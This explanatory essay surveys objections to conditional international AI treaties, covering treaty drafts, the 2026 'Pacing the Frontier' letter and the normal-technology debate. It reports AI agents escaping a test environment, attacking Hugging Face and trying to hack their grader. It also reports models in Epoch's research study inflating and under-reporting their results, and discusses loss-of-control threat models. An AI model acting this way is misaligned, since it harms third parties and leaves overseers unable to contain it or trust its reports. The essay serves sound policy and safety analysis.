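# Objections that conditional international AI treaties are premature or counterproductive

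## What a conditional AI treaty would do, and who objects

A conditional AI treaty is an agreement between states whose main restrictions take effect only when artificial intelligence reaches a stated danger point. Until then, companies can keep building and selling AI under fairly light rules. After that, the signatory governments must slow or halt certain kinds of AI development within their borders. Proponents aim such treaties at the most capable general-purpose models. A few companies, called "frontier developers", train these models, mostly in the United States and China. Proponents' concerns include AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, and above all a loss of human control over AI systems, which some researchers think could end in human extinction.

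In 2026, discussion turned to one danger point, automated AI research, in which AI systems design, train and test new AI systems with little human labour. Each generation could then build a better successor, and AI might advance faster than anyone can understand it. No states have signed a conditional treaty. Nonprofit groups have drafted versions, and employees of AI companies have called for the groundwork. Critics who agree on little else have replied that the effort is premature or would do harm.

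### How the treaty would work

The states first agree on a trigger, the event or measurement that brings the restrictions into force. The simplest trigger is a compute threshold, a set number of calculations used to train a model. Regulators can track chips and estimate calculations, and models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. But compute is only loosely linked to danger, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. A capability trigger is closer to what negotiators fear. For example, states might agree that restrictions start when AI systems can do most AI research by themselves.

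Somebody then has to judge whether AI has reached the trigger. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a disagreement about the burden of proof among the researchers whose proposals it reviews. Righetti assumes that policymakers will need proof that a model is dangerous, and recommends tests that would leave the public in no doubt, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon. Miotti and Wasil instead want developers to supply positive evidence of safety. Their approach would put the restrictions into effect in doubtful cases, when a requirement to prove danger would not.

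The restrictions begin once the judging body has ruled, and governments enforce them against developers on their own territory. They end when a further condition is met, such as a developer showing that a model is safe or researchers solving the problem that prompted the pause. Alaga and Schuett (2023) worked out a similar sequence for companies in *Coordinated Pausing*. A developer tests its model for dangerous capabilities. Each time the model fails a set of tests, that developer and others pause certain research and development while analysts investigate. Competitors who agree to stop work together may break antitrust law, which Alaga and Schuett count among the main obstacles. This legal risk is one reason to have governments run such an arrangement.

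### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in TIME in November 2024. The signatories, which would include at least the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. AI safety institutes, the public bodies several governments have set up to test advanced models, would set that threshold. The Observatory judged all AI of that time to be far below the danger level, so the treaty would not have halted any training at first.

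In a March 2025 paper, Scholefield and colleagues replaced this single switch with a model-by-model procedure. Models come under oversight if they exceed a compute threshold, which the safety institutes would set and revise. The international proposals they review put the threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ floating-point operations (a computer's basic arithmetic steps), a ten-thousandfold range, so even people who want a treaty disagree widely about where oversight should start.

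The institutes or other public bodies would examine models above the threshold during development, with access to at least some of their inner workings. Auditors would also inspect the developer's information security and risk management, and cloud companies would report how much compute their customers use. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the states would have to make sure its development paused. Ideally the rules would cover military as well as civilian models. Scholefield and colleagues also reject the exemption that some other drafters grant to a joint international laboratory.

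The proposed treaty's list of provisions has no separate rule for ending a pause. Presumably a developer may resume once it convinces the institutes that the risk has become acceptable. Audits and reporting would start before any pause, as soon as a model crosses the threshold. Someone who accepts that a pause is far off can therefore still object to the burden in the years before it.

### The MIRI draft

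The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if companies build it with present methods, published a very different draft in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Its restrictions, which include a ban on large training runs and limits on some AI research, apply as soon as the agreement comes into force. Only their removal is conditional. They last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

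The United States and China would lead the coalition and form an executive council that could later admit others. Member states would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor what their owners do with them, while the public kept its access to current AI applications. Scher and colleagues argue against waiting for a trigger because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities, so a limit set too high could fail badly. Delay may also make any agreement harder to police, because chips spread and AI progress may start to speed itself up.

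They acknowledge that humanity would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, industry and financial markets would lose money, and the agreement would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They accept all this because they think a race to superintelligence is worse, and they argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would be intolerable. A reader who thinks extinction is far less likely will weigh the tradeoff differently. The objection that a treaty is premature applies much more strongly to this draft than to one whose strictest rules are dormant.

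### "Pacing the Frontier"

Both drafts came from nonprofits. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), people who build frontier AI asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing here means limiting how fast the most advanced AI improves, without necessarily stopping it. The signatories wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then accelerate beyond human understanding or control, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone.

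The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the first day as *Pacing the Frontier*, when it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The total had risen to 1,324 by the time Simon Willison described the statement on his weblog. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces an early tally that used LinkedIn headcounts to estimate that about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. Although few employees signed, the signatories included a large part of the scientific leadership. Among them were Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

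The signatories asked for preparation, not an immediate slowdown, and did not specify what would trigger one, who would judge whether it was needed, or what would be restricted. Dean Ball of OpenAI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said he did not know whether or when a slowdown might be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for carrying one out. Someone who considers a slowdown premature could therefore sign without contradiction. Nate Soares of MIRI, by contrast, complained that the wording played down a danger to civilisation. The Next Web reported in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* that, on the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg attacked rival laboratories for talk "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

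### Amodei's essay

Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he called for developers to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was slight, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar, more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

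He asks each frontier developer to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed to this at once. He also asks companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.

Amodei asks governments to require other frontier developers to accept evaluators too, and to support forms of coordination between companies that would otherwise run into legal trouble. He says the United States and other democracies should then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance. He does not demand that these steps happen strictly in order. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had suggested in *How to pace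 the US frontier* that it may be good to begin with domestic regulation and extend it abroad later.

None of this amounts to a conditional treaty. Amodei wants pacing to begin now, but says this doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposed a US law that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also wanted the US government to seek coordination with China on safety and keep its export controls. So a prominent advocate of slowing down shares some of the objections to a treaty that could order a halt.

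The US government took a milder course. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The day's terms were to "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", in the words of the summary accompanying Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

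### Who objects

Mowshowitz argues in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026) that sincere disagreements over AI policy usually stem from different expectations about how fast AI will advance and what it will be able to do. These differences explain some, but not all, of the opposition to treaties.

Accelerationists think faster AI progress is good, and they often expect it to be very rapid. They argue that slowing it does more harm than it prevents, because patients wait longer for cures and rival states may catch up. Some also distrust the controls themselves. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with accelerationists, notes that any groundwork for an international deal brings cries of "international tyranny".

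The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor view AI as a normal technology and expect it to spread gradually and stay under human control, as electricity and the internet did. If they are right, the event that would trigger a conditional treaty may never come in the form its drafters imagine. They are also wary of nonproliferation, which tries to reduce danger by limiting who can build or obtain a technology. They put more trust in resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source.

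AI ethics scholars study the harms that existing systems cause, such as discrimination, surveillance and the mistreatment of workers. Many want more regulation of AI, but fear that a treaty about loss of control would leave these problems unaddressed. They can point to Scholefield and colleagues, who acknowledge that inequality and risks to the labour market and the environment are important but leave them out of their proposal. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a related worry about who would be in charge. He wants regulation and agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but asks whether an industry with so much to gain should police itself.

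An accelerationist and an ethics scholar may both reject a conditional AI treaty, though the accelerationist wants fewer rules on AI and the ethics scholar wants more. Evidence can also support one objection while weakening another. Proof that AI was about to automate its own research would strengthen the accelerationist's case that AI will bring enormous benefits, but it would count heavily against the view that AI is a normal technology.

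### Premature or counterproductive

The objection that a treaty is premature can stop being true, so anyone who makes it should explain what would have to change. For example, Amodei argues in his essay that a pause made little sense when people proposed it in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026, in his view, researchers were able to learn enough from the models that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

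A treaty is counterproductive if it worsens what it is meant to improve. Delaying such a treaty would not help unless something else changed. For example, a treaty that would drive research into secret military programmes now would do so later too.

Conditional treaties are designed to address the objection that they are premature, since their heaviest restrictions take effect only after the trigger. An objector must then show that it is too soon even to write the rules, or to start the audits that come before a pause. The design does less to address the objection that such treaties are counterproductive, because developers who expect a future limit can react to it now, perhaps by rushing to get ahead of it.

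### Assuming that compliance can be checked

Many people also dismiss AI treaties because they think states would cheat undetected. The remaining objections can be judged separately by assuming that the parties could check one another's compliance well enough to catch serious violations. Better inspection would not prevent any harm that a treaty would still do under that assumption.

The assumption is optimistic but not absurd. Scher and colleagues consider verification practical because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial intelligence as the most feasible methods, followed by remote sensing of data centres, inspections, and finally devices built into the chips. They warn that verification may get harder as access to compute spreads, and Scher and colleagues admit that new ways of developing AI could weaken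 their scheme.

The assumption covers only compliance with restrictions already in force. Inspectors might confirm that a data centre has stopped a forbidden training run and still have no reliable way to tell whether AI had reached the danger point that justified stopping it.

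## Whether the risks are too speculative to justify a treaty

A treaty trigger is useful only if there is a danger for it to detect. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why they doubt that AI poses the kind of danger treaty drafters have in mind. Their reasoning supports the objection that governments would be restricting AI to prevent a catastrophe that may be impossible, and that the restrictions would do real damage if, as is more likely, AI resembles earlier technologies.

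Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, but they expect it to transform economies over several decades. They describe what they consider the median outcome and don't assign it a probability.

### The normal technology argument

Narayanan and Kapoor begin by separating three processes that people often lump together as AI progress. Invention is developing new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation is making products from those methods. Diffusion is people and firms adopting the products and changing how they work. Invention can be very fast while diffusion stays slow, and the large economic effects come only with diffusion.

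Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electric dynamos did little for productivity. The gains came after factory owners redesigned whole buildings around the production line and reorganised the work inside them. They see signs of a similar lag in AI. In August 2024, 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

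Safety concerns slow diffusion further. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help detect an infection the doctor has not yet noticed. Failures like this give institutions good reason to adopt complex models slowly.

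Narayanan and Kapoor intend their argument to hold even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, which is what matters most for a treaty. They think that benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, so the speed of research does not directly affect either. They allow that AI might one day speed up AI research without limit, but think it more likely that automation will increase gradually, with no single moment at which recursive self-improvement (AI systems building ever better successors without human help) begins. If they are right, a treaty trigger that tracks automated AI research measures the wrong thing.

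Narayanan and Kapoor then distinguish an AI system's capability, which is what it can do, from its power, which is its ability to change its environment. They accept that capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but argue that humans would lose control only if capable systems also acquired a great deal of power and used it against human interests. Researchers who fear superintelligence tend to think it is hard to prevent AI systems from acquiring power, so they concentrate on alignment, which means getting the systems to act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead concentrate on keeping power away from the systems. They also doubt that AI will far surpass people who have AI to help them. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests, and events could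 refute either prediction.

There are many ways to keep power away from AI besides alignment. A company can audit a system before using it and monitor it afterwards. Circuit breakers can stop a system automatically when it crosses a safety limit. Under the security principle of least privilege, each system gets only the access its task requires. Organisations also try systems in minor roles before trusting them with major ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of something important. A harder case is an AI system that behaves well only until it has enough power to do otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an engineering problem, and expect AI to help developers detect it.

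In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Restricting powerful AI to a few supervised developers, they argue, would concentrate the market and create single points of failure. They would rather make society more resilient. They add that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They still favour early warning systems, incident reporting and international cooperation, and they advise governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently from the paper's forecast.

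### The reply that AI is abnormal

The fullest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that at the time expected AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. The paper argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of diffusion, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious. One study found that 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions, even though hospitals may still lack a good sepsis predictor. Another found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

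Such surveys count users but give little information about how much those users rely on AI, a weakness Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out in adoption figures. The doctors are still a problem for their theory, because many started consulting a chatbot without waiting for their hospital to approve it. Institutional caution therefore did not slow diffusion as the theory predicted.

The AI Futures Project makes a stronger case about AI companies. The scenario it fears begins with developers using AI to build better AI. These companies are skilled at using their own models, face little regulation and can put a new model to work at once, so the obstacles that delay AI in hospitals or factories may not slow them. The group is also not reassured by the prediction that automation will increase gradually, because exponential growth is gradual too and can still be too fast for anyone to respond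 to.

The two sides differ on control mainly in what they expect AI systems to be like. The AI Futures Project agrees that audits and monitoring are valuable while AI is roughly as capable as humans, and says they might work indefinitely if AI stayed at that level. It compares controlling more capable AI to defending against a hostile intelligence service, which takes more than good passwords. An agency also has to make sure its own staff aren't working for the other side, and the group sees alignment as the equivalent for AI.

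Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and dynamics of its own. But military competition is one of the main reasons states might refuse to slow down alone, and so one of the main reasons to want a treaty. Their argument therefore can't show that a treaty is unnecessary.

### Whether anyone can estimate the probability

The MIRI draft treats even a 10 percent chance of extinction as intolerable. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such figures as a basis for policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (July 2024), they examined three ways a forecaster might persuade a sceptic.

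Forecasters can estimate a risk from similar past events, as insurers do when they use the records of comparable drivers. Human extinction through AI has no such record. People have tried comparing it to animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but these comparisons are little help in estimating the chance of building superintelligence or losing control of it. Forecasters can also use a reliable model, as astronomers do when they estimate the frequency of large asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how size and frequency are related, but nobody has an equivalent theory of technological progress and politics.

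Estimates of extinction risk from AI rest on personal judgement and vary enormously. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, AI experts and experienced forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another about extinction risks. The AI experts' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent, and the forecasters' was 0.38 percent. The 75th-percentile estimate among AI experts was 12 percent, at least a hundred times the 25th-percentile estimate among forecasters. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others.

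A forecaster's past accuracy doesn't show whether to believe their estimates of small risks. A forecaster who knows the true probability of every event is better than one who gives the same answers but never goes below 1 percent, and the difference matters greatly for rare catastrophes. Yet it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to have a 95 percent chance that the Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, would rank the better forecaster first. Someone could therefore exaggerate small risks many times over, and nobody could tell from their record. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that many do, because people who already expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

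*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends the use of probabilities. It argues that numerical forecasts let others check who has been right about AI progress, and that they can supplement scenarios and qualitative predictions. This defense works for questions that events will soon settle, such as when AI will pass a certain test, but not for estimates of the probability of extinction.

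In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor add that catastrophic misalignment is a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that in early 2025 had an estimated 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They say nuclear war is different because no observation made now could reveal whether it will happen.

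The AI Futures Project considers this distinction incoherent. Forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. On Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of its probability before 2050 ranged from 16 to 40 percent, and unknown facts about political leaders' intentions could be as decisive as unknown facts about AI. The group also argues that dismissing speculative risks is dangerous. In early March 2020, some commentators played down the new coronavirus because predictions of a global pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions, although simple extrapolation pointed to one. The group concedes that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing. It claims only that great uncertainty does not justify acting as if safety were certain.

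Narayanan and Kapoor argue persuasively that no specific estimate of the risk should carry much weight, including MIRI's illustrative 10 percent, but this doesn't show that the risk is small. Their own recommendations also depend on a judgement about how likely AI is to be a normal technology, which they can't measure any better than their opponents can. They suggest that governments should prefer policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Advocates of conditional treaties can claim that their proposals meet this standard.

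### Whether AI is automating its own research

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, reviewed the evidence behind the *Pacing the Frontier* statement. IFP divided AI research into software engineering and "research taste", meaning judgement about which experiments are worth trying.

The evidence on software engineering was strong. The length of programming tasks that AI could complete, measured by how long they take a human, had been doubling about every seven months. In one exercise in speeding up the training of an AI model, Anthropic's models significantly outperformed humans given the same amount of time.

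Evidence on research taste was less clear, and the main results came from Anthropic. Over eight months, its models became proficient at problems from its staff's work that had no clear specification and several possible approaches. In a separate project, its models and two human researchers each spent five to seven days proposing and testing ideas on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 percent and the humans by 23 percent.

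METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, used a simple model based on such trends to forecast that AI would be able to do more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expected full automation by 2028. But IFP found only limited evidence that partial automation was already making AI improve faster. On Anthropic's own benchmarks, its recent Mythos models followed a new, higher trend, but as of August the research group Epoch AI had found no recent speedup in general capabilities. IFP also warned that full automation might only sustain the existing rate of progress, for example because developers might run short of data, or because progress in fields with checkable answers, such as mathematics, might not carry over to messier work.

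*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI could complete a research project alone. Epoch gave two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of processor time each but no internet access, and told them to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. It compared their results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-invented technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that describes this technique.

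Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human method's gain. Sol achieved 35 percent of it on a generous reading, but its technique made training much slower and seems to be copied from earlier methods. The figure fell to 15 percent when Epoch compared the methods over similar training times and excluded improvements outside the rules. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also reported inflated results. They repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from lucky ones, despite writing in their reasoning that this would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol did not mention them.

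While Epoch was finishing the study, companies released newer models that had probably been trained on the human paper. These models only had to carry out a known idea, which should have been easier. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing the human method, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce the method and stopped after several disappointing experiments. None of these models fully solved the task, so Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them. They also call recent progress exceptionally fast.

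*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published on Narayanan and Kapoor's website, drew a similar conclusion from two case studies. Agents now make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, but in much of AI research it isn't. This is the 2025 essay's argument about benchmarks, that the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles professional work.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) strengthened the case that AI research and development is accelerating. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. More computing power could not account for the change,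 and the team tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence again comes from tasks with clear answers.

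METR's findings are compatible with Epoch's, because an assistant can greatly speed up a research team without being able to replace it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of 30 November describes agents that write code, run experiments and, in some projects, test their own ideas, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents are speeding up the company's research but perform unevenly. Even the strongest models of late 2026 fell short on ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

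The evidence for the normal technology view is mixed. Its predictions that AI would take over research gradually and that checkable tasks would make AI look more capable than it is both look reasonable so far. But it also predicts various speed limits on progress in AI methods, and METR did not find one at Anthropic. Automated AI research is no longer speculative in the sense of lacking evidence, though it is much less certain whether it would lead to catastrophe.

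### The attack on Hugging Face

The most direct evidence about loss of control is the July 2026 incident that alarmed Amodei. According to IFP, several instances of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of an isolated internal test environment. They took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters and then attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute later reported similar but less involved incidents. METR has since published a brief independent investigation of how OpenAI's agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated.

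The incident is hard to reconcile with one part of the normal technology argument. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to gain access to important systems step by step, as it proves reliable, with its failures coming to light while the stakes are low. These models gained access without authorization, before OpenAI had released them, and harmed a company that had not chosen to use them. A product's gradual spread through society does not protect against a failure during its development. The incident also shows that a frontier developer can fail to contain its own models, and that several agents can cooperate in ways nobody asked for.

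The incident does not show that AI systems can resist a determined effort to shut them down, or that they seek lasting power. Amodei says the agents also tried to hack the system grading them, so they may have been making a crude attempt to score well. The damage was slight. Someone who holds the normal technology view could reasonably call it a serious security failure and recommend better isolation, narrower permissions and closer monitoring. Someone who worries about loss of control would answer that the same failure in a much more capable system might leave nobody able to apply those remedies. The incident cannot settle this disagreement because it involved only the models of its time.

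### Waiting for better evidence

Requiring better evidence before agreeing to a treaty can favour inaction, because the drawbacks of restricting AI are visible immediately, while the clearest evidence of a catastrophe would come only once it had happened. Governments that insist on proof will tend to respond late to risks that develop quickly.

AI companies also hold much of the evidence. METR's access terms let Anthropic remove non-public information, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but outsiders can't check them properly. If a government waits for public proof that AI research is accelerating dangerously, the companies in the race will partly decide when it gets that proof.

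This supports disclosure rules more than restrictions. The AI Futures Project, which regards Narayanan and Kapoor as about 75 percent allies, joins them in endorsing transparency requirements, incident reports and whistleblower protection. The two sides still disagree about whether states should also agree in advance to slow AI development.

### Whether a conditional treaty avoids the dispute

Advocates of a conditional treaty respond to the charge of speculation by arguing that the treaty binds only if the disputed event occurs. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI will never reach the trigger and companies will carry on as before, but if the two are wrong, the restrictions will be ready. People who disagree about whether the event will occur could therefore sign the same agreement.

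This works only if preparation is cheap and the trigger rarely fires by mistake. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, f the probability that the trigger fires when it is not, K the cost of preparing, C the cost of needless restrictions, and B the net benefit of restrictions when they are needed. If the trigger never misses a real danger, the treaty is worth having when

p × B > K + (1 − p) × f × C

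When K and f are close to zero, almost any p justifies the treaty, so the dispute over probabilities matters only when they are larger. With invented figures of 1 for K, 100 for C and 1,000 for B, a treaty whose trigger never fires falsely is worthwhile once the danger is more than 0.1 percent likely. If the trigger fires falsely one time in five, the danger has to be about 2 percent likely. In the 2022 tournament, both groups' median estimates of extinction risk were above 0.1 percent, but only the AI experts' median was above 2 percent. With these figures, then, a fairly ordinary error rate would be enough to divide the two groups over a treaty that both would support if its trigger were perfect. A higher value for B would lower the required probability, but Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute that number as well.

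Events at Anthropic suggest that false or disputed triggers would be common. The company's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets it when overall AI capabilities are advancing, or Anthropic expects them to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, provided that automation is a plausible cause. In a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read METR's report and concluded that Anthropic had probably crossed it already. The estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, so they fall on both sides of the threshold.

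If a treaty had used this threshold, its members would have spent November 2026 arguing over whether they had to act. Measurement is also unlikely to become easier. Later that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reported that the relevant abilities were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

A trigger can also fire correctly when there is little danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed an early warning threshold. Such a threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger is serious, but if a treaty had ordered a halt at that point, it would have stopped work on models that both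 the developer and an outside reviewer thought posed little catastrophic risk.

This reply does not fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who allow that AI might come to do most AI research but deny that this would make catastrophe likely. A treaty triggered by automated AI research could therefore bind even if they are entirely right, so they would have no reason to regard it as a neutral compromise. Negotiators could instead choose a trigger closer to the harm, such as repeated escapes from containment that developers fail to stop. Sceptics could accept that more readily, but it might come too late. Righetti's disagreement with Miotti and Wasil over the burden of proof is about the same choice of trigger.

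The burden of preparation would be small under the Observatory's original proposal and larger under the version by Scholefield and colleagues, in which audits start before any pause. The reply does not work for MIRI's draft, which has no trigger, so nearly all of the treaty's burdens would apply even if the sceptics were right about the risks.

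## Whether it is too early to write the rules

Someone can believe that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe and still think governments should not write a treaty about it yet. Governments may not know enough to choose the right rules. They may also be unable to agree on any, in which case years of diplomacy would produce nothing, or a text that its signatories abandon as soon as it matters. Better evidence of the danger would not by itself remove either worry.

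### Leicht's political argument

Anton Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that governments are very unlikely to agree in advance on meaningful controls for powerful AI. He calls such controls "a priori" governance and includes conditional commitments among them, along with treaties and new institutions. His objection therefore applies even to a treaty whose obligations depend on a trigger.

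Leicht's opening example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the fleets of five powers. The naval arms race had continued for four years after the First World War, although it was expensive and people had good arguments for ending it. He says an agreement became possible only when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships.

Leicht sees no such change of interests in AI. The United States builds most frontier models and can regulate them at home, so it wants little from other countries on AI policy. Washington would distrust any country that joined a Chinese initiative, and smaller powers have little leverage over either side. Checking compliance is also politically difficult, because a government has to open closely guarded models and data centres to outsiders. This part of his case would hold even if inspectors could catch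 serious violations.

Governments will also keep changing their minds about what kind of issue AI is. The European Union's AI Act began as technical legislation on a marginal issue. Once AI became politically important, ministers and heads of government took over from the officials who had negotiated the early compromises. These leaders had different priorities and little reason to trust those compromises, and the act almost failed. Leicht expects the same of any treaty that takes years to negotiate, since governments that start by discussing deepfakes or jobs may end up arguing about strategic advantage.

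A conditional treaty is especially vulnerable to this problem. Its restrictions start just when AI has become far more powerful, and therefore far more valuable to the states that agreed to restrain it. A government that signed when the trigger seemed remote might then decide it had made a bad deal.

Leicht's forecast, made around early 2025, has held up fairly well. Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign in June of an AI arms control agreement. The next month China and 28 other countries founded a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, while the United States kept making policy through executive action and company plans. Some countries were evidently less afraid of joining a Chinese initiative than Leicht expected. The United States and China have a dialogue on AI, but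 it has not produced binding limits.

Leicht would prepare for crises instead. Governments might act together after an engineered pathogen or a major cyberattack, or once an AI race had begun to hurt the countries leading it. He wants experts to have short, modular proposals "in the drawer", so that leaders at a late-night summit could adopt the parts they liked. His model is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which addressed one danger from one country. He admits the deal did not last, and that leaders negotiating under pressure can make terrible mistakes, as they did at Versailles in 1919.

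He and the supporters of a conditional treaty therefore agree that somebody should draft the rules early, but disagree about whether states should sign them early. Signing early uses up political effort on terms that may not survive. But drafting alone doesn't get inspectors trained or chips located, and a crisis may not leave time for either. Even MIRI, which thinks the matter extremely urgent, would give governments 120 days to find their large clusters of AI chips and move them into declared facilities.

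### LeCun's jet engines

In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Andrea Miotti (2026) called in June for a worldwide ban. Miotti runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for one. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, replied that this was like banning jet engines in 1920.

CoinGeek reported an earlier version of LeCun's comparison, in which regulating AI was like regulating jet airlines in the mid-1920s, about 15 years before the first jet aircraft flew. LeCun also called the debate about existential risk "very premature". The argument is that nobody can write sensible safety rules for a machine that has no working design yet, and that rules based on today's systems would burden useful products and might not apply to the dangerous machine once somebody built it.

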